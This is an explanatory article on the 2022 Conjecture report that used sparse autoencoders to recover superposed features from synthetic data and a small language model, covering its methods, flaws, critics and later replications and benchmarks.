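# Sharkey, Braun and Millidge's 2022 report on sparse autoencoders and superposition

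## The problem the report addressed

"Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders" is an interim research report in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what trained neural networks compute and how. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture, posted it on the web forum LessWrong in December 2022. They found that a very simple neural network, trained to copy its input while keeping most of its hidden units at zero, can recover the directions they had used to build a synthetic dataset. When they applied the same method to a small language model, the results looked so different from those on the synthetic data that they drew no firm conclusion. They called the work preliminary and released it early so that other groups could build on it. Two papers did so in 2023.

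### Features, neurons and superposition

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers called an activation vector. A vector of n numbers is a point in an n-dimensional space, called the activation space. Two kinds of activation vector matter here in transformers, the architecture of most language models. The first is the residual stream, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes as a running vector that every part of the model reads from and adds to. The second comes from the MLP layer inside each transformer block. This layer multiplies the residual stream at one token position by a matrix, then applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number separately. The outputs of that function are the activations of the layer's neurons.

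Interpretation would be easy if every neuron stood for one property of the input. Some do, such as the neurons that detect curves in the image classifier InceptionV1. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, and neurons that stand for a single property seem to be rare in large language models. Researchers therefore often look for features instead, which are directions in activation space that they take to stand for one property of the input. On this view, an activation vector is a weighted sum of the directions of the features present. The classic example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language software uses to represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen".

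*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), published by the AI company Anthropic in September of that year, was the immediate prompt for the Conjecture work. It argued that polysemantic neurons are to be expected if a network represents more features than it has neurons. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network could use these extra directions to represent more features, an arrangement called superposition. The features would then interfere with one another, so that when one is active, its neighbours look slightly active too. This interference does little harm if features are sparse, that is, seldom active, because two neighbours then rarely occur together and a nonlinear function can filter out small errors.

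"Toy Models of Superposition" demonstrated superposition in a network small enough to inspect. The network compressed five features of unequal importance into two numbers and was trained to reconstruct all five, passing the output through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. The outcome depended on how often the features were active. When all five were always active, the network represented the two most important ones along perpendicular axes and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. In related experiments, a version without the ReLU never kept more features than it had numbers to represent them, however rarely the features were active.

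The evidence for superposition in real networks was indirect. Elhage and colleagues noted that InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where one would expect features to be rarer, and that the first MLP layer of a language model tends to be extremely polysemantic. Both observations fit the theory, but neither shows a feature in superposition. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks."

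"Toy Models of Superposition" acknowledged that nobody had a satisfactory definition of a feature. If any function of the input counts, then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat", which seems wrong. If only properties that people can understand count, the definition excludes any that a network has discovered but people have not. The paper settled loosely on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. The definition matters for Sharkey, Braun and Millidge's report because a method meant to find a network's true features assumes that a definite set of them exists.

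### Three ways of dealing with it

The Anthropic team cared about superposition for safety reasons. They wanted to list every feature in a model, which would go a long way towards showing that the model contains no mechanism for, say, deliberate deception. Listing the neurons would be enough in a network without superposition, but nobody knows what to list in a network with it.

Elhage and colleagues set out three strategies:

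- Train models that have no superposition. In their toy networks this was easy: they added an L1 penalty, a training cost proportional to the sum of the absolute activations, which pushes most activations to zero. They expected a large loss of performance in real models, which probably benefit a good deal from superposition.
- Leave the model alone and find, afterwards, an "overcomplete basis", a set of feature directions larger than the number of dimensions.
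- Combine the two, by changing the model enough to make the later search easier.

Searching for features after training does not damage the model, but nobody knows how many features to look for. The directions found this way also don't correspond to any visible part of the network, so someone still has to connect them to its weights. The scale is daunting too. For a large language model, they imagined having to break down a table of activations, with millions of neurons on one side and billions of tokens on the other, into perhaps a thousand times as many features as neurons.

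Sharkey, Braun and Millidge took up this strategy. In a comment on the web version of the paper by Elhage and colleagues, they wrote that the paper's results and strategic picture had inspired their work, which aimed to address some of the difficulties just listed.

### Why sparsity makes the problem solvable

A two-dimensional activation space can represent three features with the directions f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−1/2, √3/2) and f₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2), which lie 120 degrees apart. If exactly one feature is active on each input, with some positive strength, then every activation vector lies on one of three rays from the origin, and plotting enough of them shows all three directions.

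Principal component analysis, the standard tool for finding important directions in data, cannot do this. It picks the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on, so it finds at most two directions in a plane. If the three features in this example are equally common and equally strong, the data vary by the same amount in every direction, and any pair of perpendicular axes fits equally well. No two of the features are perpendicular, so the pair the method returns can match at most one of them. One practical reason the Conjecture team gave for their project was that many of the best-known methods for extracting features find no more directions than there are dimensions.

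The active feature can be identified in this example because only one feature is active at a time. The three directions add up to zero, so adding equal amounts of all three doesn't move a point. The point (2, 0) therefore equals 2f₁, but also 3f₁ + f₂ + f₃ and 5f₁ + 3f₂ + 3f₃. Linear algebra alone allows infinitely many such combinations for every point, but for (2, 0) only 2f₁ uses a single feature.

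The features must be sparse enough for the number of dimensions, though. If two of the three features could be active at once, the points would fill the whole plane, and any three directions that surround the origin would account for every point with at most two of them active. More dimensions allow more features to be active together. Elhage and colleagues cite results from compressed sensing, a related field in which the directions are known and only the strengths have to be recovered. If k of h possible features are active, recovery takes at least on the order of k log(h/k) dimensions. This number grows almost in proportion to the number of active features but only slowly with the number of possible ones, so a modest layer might hold many rare features in recoverable form.

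The general problem can now be put exactly. Let n be the number of dimensions and h the number of features, with h larger than n. Write the feature directions side by side as the columns of a matrix F, with n rows and h columns. Each input has a list x of h strengths, none of them negative and only a few of them above zero, and its activation vector is

y = Fx.

The problem is to find F from a large collection of vectors y, without knowing any of the lists x. The order of F's columns is arbitrary, and so is their length, since doubling a column and halving the matching strengths leaves every y unchanged. A solution therefore only has to find the right set of directions.

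### Sparse coding before 2022

Neuroscientists had been working on this problem since the 1990s under the name of sparse coding. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked why cells in the first visual area of the mammalian brain respond to short edges at particular places and angles. They modelled a patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of basic patterns and looked for patterns that would let a few weights do most of the work. In the notation above, they minimised

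‖y − Fx‖² + λ Σ S(xᵢ),

leaving out a scaling constant. The first term measures how badly the sum rebuilds the patch. The second charges for activity, and λ sets the exchange rate between the two. They tried several versions of the charge S, among them the absolute value |x|, which is the L1 penalty, and got similar results with each. Learning went back and forth between two steps. For each patch they held the patterns fixed and found the cheapest weights; then, averaging over many patches, they adjusted the patterns a little to reduce the remaining error.

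Trained on natural scenes, the procedure produced localised, oriented edge patterns much like those the brain cells respond to. Principal component analysis had not produced such patterns. In a companion paper, *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, Olshausen and Field (1996) explained that the analysis uses only correlations between pairs of pixels, while describing even a line or an edge takes the joint behaviour of at least three. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) were particularly interested in the case with more patterns than input dimensions, which is the one that matters for superposition.

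The 1996 *Nature* paper also describes a test similar to the later one at Conjecture. Before using photographs, Olshausen and Field made artificial images from components they had chosen, including overlapping ones, and confirmed that the algorithm recovered those components.

Others later applied the technique to language. It is also known as dictionary learning, because the learned set of directions is called a "dictionary". Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, claimed that the embedding of an ambiguous word such as "tie" is a weighted sum of the vectors its separate senses would have had, with each sense weighted by how often it occurs. To test this, they merged randomly chosen pairs of words into single invented words, retrained the embeddings, and compared each new vector with the sum their theory predicted. With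 ten merged pairs and one common type of embedding, the cosine similarity (1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones) averaged 0.91. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary, it was still 0.77. Elhage and colleagues credit this work with the earliest mention of superposition in artificial neural networks that they know of.

To find the senses of real words, Arora and colleagues ran sparse coding on 300-dimensional embeddings, allowing each word at most five dictionary elements. They settled on about 2,000 elements after rerunning the algorithm from different random starting points. Most elements in one run had a close match in another, so merging two dictionaries and removing duplicates gave one of about the same size. They took this agreement as a sign that the dictionary was big enough. Around 100 elements looked meaningless, and the last one or two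 assigned to a word were often mistakes.

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, extended the method from word embeddings to the hidden vectors inside a transformer. They learned one dictionary for the 768-dimensional vectors from all 12 layers of BERT, a language model from Google, using non-negative strengths and an L1 penalty. They interpreted each element by looking at the text that activated it most. One element responded to "left" as a verb meaning "departed". Its strength in the fourth layer was enough to separate the verb from other uses of the word about as well as a version of BERT trained for grammatical tagging (an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 96.5 against 96.3). Another responded to unit conversions, such as "56 to 64 inches (140 to 160 cm)". These examples suggest that the dictionary captured real patterns,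 but they cannot show that it contained the directions BERT itself uses, because nobody knows what those are.

Sparse coding of a language model's activations and the test with planted components both existed before 2022. Autoencoders, networks that rebuild their own input, were also already used for sparse coding. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge combined these to address superposition, and they chose about the simplest version available. Yun and colleagues had to run an iterative solver to find the strengths for each batch of vectors, whereas a sparse autoencoder computes them in one pass through a single layer. This makes it much easier to apply to very large collections of activations.

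### Why success was in doubt

A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its input while keeping its hidden activity low. The training objective makes no reference to the true feature directions, so an autoencoder might plausibly do well on it with the wrong ones. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge wrote that it was not obvious beforehand, to them or to a couple of other researchers working on the same problem, that training would recover the true directions.

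In the three-ray example, a dictionary made of the four compass directions, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), rebuilds every point in the plane perfectly but contains only one of the three features. Reconstruction error is therefore zero for both this dictionary and the true one. The L1 penalty does distinguish them here, because a point at distance 1 along f₂ has a penalty of 1 with the true dictionary and about 1.37 with the compass directions. But the penalty can also be lower for a wrong dictionary. Suppose f₁ and f₂ always occurred together at strength 1. Their sum, (1/2, √3/2), also has length 1, so a single dictionary element in that direction would rebuild it with a penalty of 1, whereas using the two true features would give a penalty of 2. Features in real text surely occur together to some degree, and experiments are needed to find out how much of this the method can tolerate.

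Theory gave some grounds for optimism. The report cites a proof, in a textbook by Wright and Ma, that minimising an L1 cost can recover sparse combinations of true features. It also cites work by Whittington and colleagues from 2022, who had shown that autoencoders recover the true factors behind their data under certain constraints, sparsity and non-negativity among them. Such results hold for data that meet their assumptions. Whether a language model's activations do is a separate matter, and the argument for using the method on one rests on three claims:

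1. The activation vectors of a real network are, at least approximately, sparse sums of a fixed set of feature directions.
2. A sparse autoencoder trained on such vectors recovers those directions, rather than others that rebuild the data equally well.
3. Someone who does not know the directions can tell when the autoencoder has found them.

Synthetic data are constructed as sparse sums of directions, so experiments on them can test whether an autoencoder recovers those directions and whether an observer could tell that it had, but not whether a language model's activations have this form. A poor result on a language model could mean that there is no fixed set of directions to find, that the autoencoder missed them, or that the signs of success that work on synthetic data do not carry over.

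## Recovering planted features from synthetic data

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge first tried the method on data they generated with the formula y = Fx, so they knew which directions it should find.

### Generating the data

The Conjecture team drew 512 random unit vectors in a 256-dimensional space to serve as the planted features, which form the columns of F. Random directions in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two of them is typically about 1/√256, or 0.06, ignoring the sign, but each vector's cosine with its nearest neighbour among the other 511 is about 0.2.

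Data points combined about five of these features on average, with strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. One point might be 0.8f₇ + 0.3f₉₀ + 0.5f₃₀₁. The dataset contained about 15 million such vectors.

In real text, some features are far more common than others, and some tend to occur together. To imitate this, the team drew 512 numbers from a normal distribution with random correlations and converted each to its percentile, a value between 0 and 1. They made these values decay exponentially down the list, rescaled them so that five features would be active on average, and used the results as the features' probabilities of being active. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that this correlates the probabilities but not the features themselves, because each feature switches on independently once the probabilities are set. The point was accepted in a reply. The data may therefore have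 contained less co-occurrence than the word "correlated" suggests, which matters because an L1 penalty is liable to merge features that occur together.

### The autoencoder and its score

The network has a single hidden layer. For an input y it computes

c = ReLU(Wy + b)

and outputs Dc. The list c holds the network's estimate of the strengths x, and the columns of D are the dictionary, its estimate of F. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the input's numbers, adds a constant from b and replaces a negative result with zero. The constant helps to filter out interference. Suppose a unit's weights match f₁ exactly. When f₁ is absent, the weighted sum is still not quite zero, because the active features overlap slightly with f₁. A small negative constant pushes the sum below zero, and the ReLU removes it.

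Training minimises

‖y − Dc‖² + α Σ cⱼ,

where α is the L1 coefficient. The actual code scaled the second term differently, with consequences described below. The columns of D must keep length 1, or the network could lower the penalty simply by making the columns longer and the strengths smaller.

To score a dictionary, the team used the mean max cosine similarity, or MMCS. For each planted feature, they found the dictionary element with the highest cosine similarity to it, then averaged these best matches:

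MMCS = (1/h) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(fᵢ, dⱼ).

With three planted features whose best matches are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.40, the MMCS is 0.79. The order of the dictionary elements does not affect the score, and the dictionary may be larger than the set of planted features. But three matches of 0.79 would give the same score, so Tom Lieberum, another commenter, asked to see the whole distribution. The score also does not account for surplus elements, including duplicates.

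A dictionary of 512 random directions in 256 dimensions would score about 0.19, because the best of 512 random candidates has a cosine about three standard deviations above the average. With 4,096 candidates, the score would rise only to about 0.23, so a score near 1 cannot come from chance or from the size of the dictionary.

### What the autoencoder recovered

With 512 dictionary elements, the autoencoder recovered the planted features well for values of α from about 0.03 to about 0.3. When α was too low, it could still rebuild its input accurately from the wrong directions, which confirmed that a low reconstruction error doesn't prove the features were recovered. When α was too high, too few elements became active, and eventually none did.

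Nobody knows how many features a real network has, so the team also varied the dictionary size. With α fixed at 0.1, dictionaries from one to eight times the number of planted features recovered them almost completely, and the score fell only slowly beyond that. An overly large dictionary therefore still contained the true features, but this does not establish that someone who didn't know those features could tell them apart from the surplus elements.

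In an appendix, the team reported that autoencoders trained to remove noise from their input also recovered planted features, though their scores were usually slightly lower and the noise level needed more careful tuning than α did.

The main result was easy to reproduce. In June 2023, two researchers repeated the experiments on synthetic data and obtained similar plots. They also released their code, which Conjecture had not done. Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and Adam Shai had also replicated the work.

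### Why recovery is possible

In the earlier three-ray example, the three descriptions of the point (2, 0) have L1 norms of 2, 5 and 11, and the one with the lowest norm is also the sparsest. Wright and Ma's textbook gives a general condition under which this happens. Let μ be the largest cosine, ignoring the sign, between any two columns of F. If y = Fx and x has at most 1/(2μ) entries above zero, then x has a lower L1 norm than any other list that rebuilds y exactly.

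For 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, μ is about 0.28, so this theorem covers only one active feature at a time. The theorem has to hold for the worst possible combination of features, and typical combinations are easier to recover. A stronger result in the same chapter shows that recovery is very likely for random directions if the number of dimensions is at least about 8k log(h/k) + 12k, where k of the h features are active. For five active features out of 512, this is about 245, just under the 256 dimensions the team used.

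Both results assume that F is known and only the strengths are missing. The autoencoder also has to learn the directions, and the guarantees for that are weaker. Mathematicians have proved that, given enough sparse data, the true dictionary is a local minimum of the L1 objective. Small changes to the true dictionary then make the objective worse, but training that starts elsewhere might never reach that dictionary. The autoencoder also estimates the strengths in a single pass, without searching for the list that minimizes the objective.

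The other theoretical work the report cites does deal with learning from scratch. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) studied networks whose neurons cannot have negative activity and that minimize energy, measured by the squares of the activities. They proved that, under certain conditions, each neuron in the linear network that uses the least energy responds to at most one of the independent factors behind the data. If two factors each range from −1 to 1, a neuron that computes 0.8 times one factor minus 0.6 times the other varies as much as a neuron that follows a single factor, but it can fall to −1.4 instead of −1. It therefore needs a higher baseline to avoid negative activity, which uses more energy.

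This theorem doesn't apply to superposition, because it requires at least as many neurons and input dimensions as factors, and it requires the factor directions to be at right angles. The Conjecture report also listed sparsity among the constraints that produce the effect, but Whittington and colleagues found that sparsity constraints did not separate the factors in their networks, and they credited non-negativity instead. The theory therefore makes the Conjecture result plausible but doesn't predict it, and the experiment is the better evidence.

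### Two problems with the penalty

When the Conjecture team varied α and the dictionary size together, larger dictionaries seemed to need larger values of α. Charlie Steiner found this odd. He argued in the comments that adding useless elements to a dictionary should not change the point at which the penalty becomes too strong, unless the code was dividing the loss by the number of dimensions somewhere.

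The code did almost exactly that by penalizing the average activation across the dictionary instead of the sum. The reason given in the reply to Steiner was to keep the two settings independent, but averaging had the opposite effect. About five planted features are active on each input whatever the dictionary size, so as the dictionary grows, the sum of the activations stays roughly the same while the average shrinks. The effective penalty per unit of activation was α divided by the dictionary size, so it was the same, about 0.0002, for 512 elements at α = 0.1 as for 4,096 elements at α = 0.8.

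The error also affects the finding about oversized dictionaries. At α = 0.1, the penalty for a dictionary of 4,096 elements was only an eighth as strong as for one of 512, equivalent to using α = 0.0125 with the smaller dictionary. That is below the range in which the smaller dictionary worked well, so a weak penalty may explain some of the slow decline in MMCS. When the 2023 replicators removed the division, a single value of α worked for a wide range of dictionary sizes. Sharkey later agreed that the division had been a mistake.

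The other problem comes with any L1 penalty. A commenter gave the example of a network with one feature that has to reconstruct the number 2. If it outputs x, its loss is

(2 − x)² + x.

The slope of this expression is −2(2 − x) + 1, which is zero at x = 1.5. The loss there is 1.75, compared with 2 at the true strength of 2. In general, if the true strength is a and the penalty coefficient is λ, the best output is a − λ/2, or zero if a is smaller than λ/2. The penalty therefore makes the network understate every strength and output zero for the weakest features. MMCS compares only directions, so an autoencoder can score almost perfectly and still give the wrong strength for each feature.

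### Objections to the synthetic data

Several commenters doubted that the synthetic data resembled a language model's activations. Lieberum wanted the assumptions behind the data to come from measurements of real MLP activations. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge acknowledged that their planted directions had both positive and negative entries, whereas MLP activations are usually positive.

Steiner thought that twice as many features as dimensions was too few, and Lieberum called the ratio very favourable. Sharkey replied that he had not considered how important strongly interfering features were. He said that real networks clearly had such features, and that this probably explained much of the gap between the synthetic and real results. Ryan Greenblatt objected that every planted feature had the same range of strengths, although a network need not scale its features equally. Sharkey conceded that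 he had no principled reason for using the same range and suggested making some features systematically weaker.

Greenblatt also asked why the team had picked directions at random instead of training a small network to put features into superposition and then trying to extract them. Sharkey answered that a trained network spreads its features about as far apart as possible, and that random directions in 256 dimensions are nearly as far apart and don't require training another large matrix. He liked Greenblatt's suggestion of using a network that also computes with its features. After these exchanges, he was less confident in the data.

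In 2024, other researchers ran a tiny experiment of the kind Greenblatt had proposed. They trained a network to compress four features into two numbers. The features came in two pairs, like two shapes and two colours, and each input contained one feature from each pair. The network stored the members of a pair in opposite directions, with the two pairs at right angles. Autoencoders trained on the two numbers mostly learned the diagonals between these directions, so their elements stood for combinations such as "red triangle" rather than for "red" and "triangle" separately.

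The L1 penalty favours this outcome. If the two active features have strengths a and b, the penalty is a + b when the point is described with the true directions, and √2 times the larger strength when it is described with the diagonal combinations. For independent strengths between 0 and 1, the average penalty is 1 for the true directions and slightly lower, about 0.94, for the combinations. In another version of the experiment the two strengths were always equal, which widened the gap to 1 against 0.71. But a critic pointed out, and one of the experimenters accepted, that in this version the combinations could reasonably be called the true features.

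The researchers then let three quarters of the inputs contain a single feature. The average penalty was now about 0.63 for the true directions and 0.77 for the diagonals. More of the autoencoders found the true features, but some still did not, so the penalty cannot be the only cause of the failures. Training sometimes settled on a solution that was worse even on the training objective. Features coincide much less often in the Conjecture data, where five of 512 features are active and a typical pair appears together about once in 10,000 inputs.

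### Harder synthetic data

Two groups tested recovery again in 2026 with harder data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) wrote that earlier tests, including the Conjecture experiment, had made recovery too easy by planting only about twice as many features as dimensions. They planted 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and tried four newer kinds of autoencoder that control the number of active units more directly than an L1 penalty. They gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and number of active units.

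When all features were equally common, three of the four accounted for about 67% of the variance in the data but recovered almost none of the features. One matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations on every input and sets the rest to zero, recovered 99.9% of the features. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common features.

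Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a public benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Most of the features belong to hierarchies, where a feature can be active only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" would require "dog". Features with the same parent are never active together, as "dog" and "bird" would not be under "animal". The features also differ in how often they are active and are weakly correlated. The table compares the three datasets, and its last column gives the average cosine, ignoring the sign, between a feature and its nearest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report this figure for their own data, and the other two come from their formula for random directions.

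| Dataset | Planted features | Dimensions | Active on average | Dimensions per active feature | Nearest-neighbour cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | 512 | 256 | 5 | 51 | 0.20 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 5 | 0.36 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | 23 | 0.15 |

The ratio of features to dimensions, which Steiner and Lieberum had criticised, is a poor guide to difficulty. It is more than ten times as high in SynthSAEBench as in the Conjecture data, yet neighbouring features overlap less, because overlap depends mostly on the number of dimensions. The data of Korznikov and colleagues are also hard because they have barely enough dimensions. The compressed-sensing estimate mentioned earlier, k log(h/k), is about 100 dimensions for their data, which is all they had, but only 23 for Conjecture's 256-dimensional data. TopK's success shows that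 the problem was still solvable, but the other methods' failures are weak evidence of how they would perform on less crowded data.

SynthSAEBench is less crowded, but no autoencoder recovered its features perfectly either. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds, including the L1 type, and treated each dictionary element as a detector for the planted feature it matched best. The best kind, a Matryoshka autoencoder, reached an F1 score of about 0.88. It is trained to rebuild the input both from its whole dictionary and from the first part alone. Simple classifiers trained with the correct answers averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information needed to detect those features was present. But when the strength of each feature varied widely, the L1 type's directions matched the planted ones better than those of any other kind.

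Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that these failures cannot be due to a wrong theory of how networks represent features, since they built their data to fit that theory. They blame the autoencoders and the way they are trained. However, part of the shortfall comes from their decision to give the autoencoders only 4,096 elements for 16,384 features, which encourages elements to mix several features. They did this because a language model probably has more features than any dictionary has elements.

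*Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a follow-up from March 2026, indicates how much the handicap matters. In the original tests, the best autoencoder's directions had an average cosine of 0.78 with the planted ones. A dictionary of the same size, trained with the true strengths supplied, reached only about 0.87. Anthropic's model Claude, working largely unattended, found changes that raised the autoencoder's cosine to 0.84 and its F1 score to 0.97, level with the classifiers. One of the most useful changes was to correct the first estimate of the strengths with a second pass, an idea Claude took from a 2010 paper on sparse coding. But the changes may be tuned to this one benchmark. Early trials on language models were inconclusive, and the second pass seemed to fail there at its original setting.

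## Recognising recovery when the true features are unknown

MMCS measures recovery by comparing a dictionary with the planted features, but a language model has no planted features. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge therefore looked for signs of recovery visible in the autoencoders alone. They trained many autoencoders on the synthetic data, varying the dictionary size and the L1 coefficient α, and noted how the ones that recovered the planted features differed from the rest. They then looked for the same patterns in a small language model.

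### Dead units, flat losses and matching dictionaries

The simplest sign was the appearance of dead units, hidden units that no longer activate on any input. While a dictionary has fewer elements than there are features, every element can help reduce the reconstruction error. Once each feature has its own element, any extra element only adds to the penalty, so training tends to switch it off. Dead units appeared in the synthetic experiments once the dictionary was too large. But too high an α also switches units off, so dead units indicate the right size only if α is already about right.

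The team called another sign "loss stickiness". An autoencoder with the right directions should use the same few elements on each input over a range of values of α, so its reconstruction error and total activity should both stay roughly constant. Below that range it can spread its activity over extra elements, and above it features start to drop out. The team put the two losses on a common scale, added them together and looked for a flat region in the plot. The plot was hard to read even for the synthetic data. Steiner called it "cursed", and Sharkey more or less agreed. Sharkey later dropped this sign, saying it was the worst of the three at distinguishing full from partial recovery.

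The most elaborate sign of recovery came from comparing dictionaries of different sizes. For each element of the smaller dictionary, the team found the best match in the larger one, then averaged the similarities, as in MMCS. They expected the average to peak when the smaller dictionary was the right size, because all its elements would then be true features that the larger dictionary also contained. The larger dictionary's surplus elements would not affect the score. A smaller dictionary with too few elements might blend several features into one, and the larger dictionary would not contain the same blends. If it had too many elements, some would be dead units pointing in arbitrary directions. If half were dead and matched the larger dictionary only by chance, at about 0.2, while the rest matched perfectly, the average would fall to 0.6, even though both dictionaries contained every feature.

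The team reported that the synthetic results followed this pattern. *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, the 2023 replication on synthetic data, produced similar plots for this score and the dead units.

Robert Huben, who later analysed the method's results on a small transformer, interpreted the original plot differently. The best agreement in it came from a dictionary with half as many elements as planted features, at α = 0.18. Huben suggested that a small dictionary learns the most common features first, rather than blending features. Larger dictionaries would contain those features too, so the match would be nearly perfect. The Conjecture team had mentioned that a small dictionary might learn only the most common features, but had still expected its score to be lower. If Huben is right, close agreement suggests that a dictionary's elements are stable, but the dictionary may still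 be missing features.

Agreement between dictionaries of different sizes doesn't guarantee that their elements are true features. If the L1 penalty merges two features that always occur together, the dictionaries could all learn the same merged element and match perfectly.

### The test on a language model

The team tested the autoencoders on a language model they had trained themselves. It had six layers, 31 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream. The autoencoders took the activations of an MLP layer's 1,024 neurons as input, so each dictionary element was a direction in a 1,024-dimensional space. The team collected about 15 million activation vectors and focused on the second layer, where results were roughly typical of the other layers.

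None of the three signs gave a clear answer:

- No dead units appeared, even in the largest dictionaries, which had roughly 100,000 elements.
- The combined loss dropped sharply at around 1,000 elements and had a flat region at around 32,000, but it lacked clear peaks.
- Dictionaries of different sizes agreed poorly. A faint band of better agreement ran towards the largest sizes, and the team could not tell whether it continued beyond them.

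The drop at 1,000 elements may be unrelated to features, because a dictionary with 1,024 elements can assign one to each neuron and copy the activations almost exactly, whatever they represent.

The first layer was puzzling in a different way, because dead units did appear there at around 10,240 elements. The team did not know why, but suspected that the larger dictionaries needed more training and would have developed dead units with time. Researchers at Anthropic had a similar difficulty. One commented that their loss curves had clear bends on synthetic data but so far none on real data.

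### How the estimate reached 100,000

The team reasoned that if dead units appear whenever a dictionary has more elements than there are features, and none appeared at about 100,000 elements, then the model must have more than 100,000 features. Dividing by the 256 dimensions of the residual stream gives about 390 features per dimension. The team called this "very weak, tentative evidence", and Sharkey later regretted giving a specific figure.

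Using 256 also makes the ratio look more extreme. The autoencoders analysed 1,024 neurons, which gives about 98 features per neuron. Applying the count to the residual stream assumes that every feature found among the neurons also has its own direction there.

Geometry doesn't rule out such a large number. Among 100,000 random directions in 256 dimensions, each has a cosine similarity of only about 0.27 with its nearest neighbour, compared with about 0.2 for the 512 planted features. The team cited the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which underlies the exponential growth in the number of nearly perpendicular directions as dimension increases. But *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) describes the lemma as only suggestive and notes that earlier theory had not clearly established how much superposition is possible.

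The inference from the absence of dead units is the weak step. Surplus units can stay active by fitting noise, or because training stopped before the penalty switched them off. The penalty was also weaker for larger dictionaries because of the scaling error described earlier. At the same α, the penalty on a dictionary of 100,000 elements was a hundredth of that on one of 1,000.

Later work showed that the number of dead units depends heavily on the details of training. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to a small transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). In the dictionary they studied most closely, 4% of the units were dead and another 7% were active extremely rarely. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* found no truly dead units, but about 60% of the units were active on fewer than one input in 10,000,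 and these represented essentially the same feature. That dictionary would have seemed too small by the Conjecture team's criterion, even though more than half of it was nearly useless.

Dead units are no more reliable as a sign that a dictionary is large enough. During training, Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead units to match inputs that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. This let a dictionary of the same size represent more features, so those units had died while there were still features to find.

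The Conjecture team listed several possible reasons for the mismatch between the language model and the synthetic data. The autoencoders might have been too small or insufficiently trained. The synthetic data had no background noise and only twice as many features as dimensions, and its feature frequencies and correlations may have been unrealistic. Most seriously, the language model might have had no consistent features to find. For example, a feature might correspond to a spread of directions instead of a single one. The team proposed imitating this in the synthetic data by adding small random shifts to the planted directions. They also suggested training a transformer on a simple algorithmic task, where there should be fewer features and their sparsity should be easier to work out.

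Sharkey thought a shortage of data was a likely cause. In reply to a question, he confirmed that the published losses came from the training data, so readers could not tell from them whether the autoencoders were merely fitting noise. The commenter also proposed checking for false positives by running the method on data that clearly has few features, such as a dozen clusters of points. Bricken and colleagues later trained on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer half as wide, more than 500 times as many vectors as the Conjecture team used. They found that more data made the features look sharper and easier to interpret.

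### Smaller models, clearer results

In April 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge of Conjecture posted a short follow-up, *Minor sparse coding update*. They used a much smaller language model, with 16 dimensions in its residual stream and 64 neurons in each MLP layer. They also made the synthetic data harder by planting eight times as many features as dimensions and changing how quickly the features' frequencies fell off. The plots for the synthetic data and the language model data now looked much more alike.

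Sharkey, Braun and Millidge very tentatively estimated that the model's third layer had between 512 and 1,024 features, or 8 to 16 per neuron. They estimated from a labelled subset that about 600 would be easy to label. They suspected that severe undertraining had caused the earlier mismatch. However, they had changed both the language model and the synthetic data, so it's unclear which change improved the match.

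The slides list labels for a random sample of 31 dictionary elements. Some are very specific, such as the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", commas after numbers, Greek letters, and the 9 in dates beginning with "19". But Sharkey and colleagues marked six of the 31 as definitely or possibly polysemantic. One responded to both abbreviations for "equations" and parts of words about the brain. Some of the others look mixed too, including one for the word "parking" and the token "Im". Sharkey and colleagues had not yet compared the elements with individual neurons or random directions, so the sample could not show that the autoencoder made the model easier to interpret.

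In June 2023, the two researchers who had replicated the synthetic experiments repeated this test on their own six-layer transformer, which had a 32-dimensional residual stream and 128 neurons in each MLP layer. They plotted the score of every element, as Lieberum had asked the Conjecture team to do, rather than reporting only the average match between dictionaries. The scores fell into two groups. One was close to 1, meaning a larger dictionary contained an almost identical element, and the other was around 0.3.

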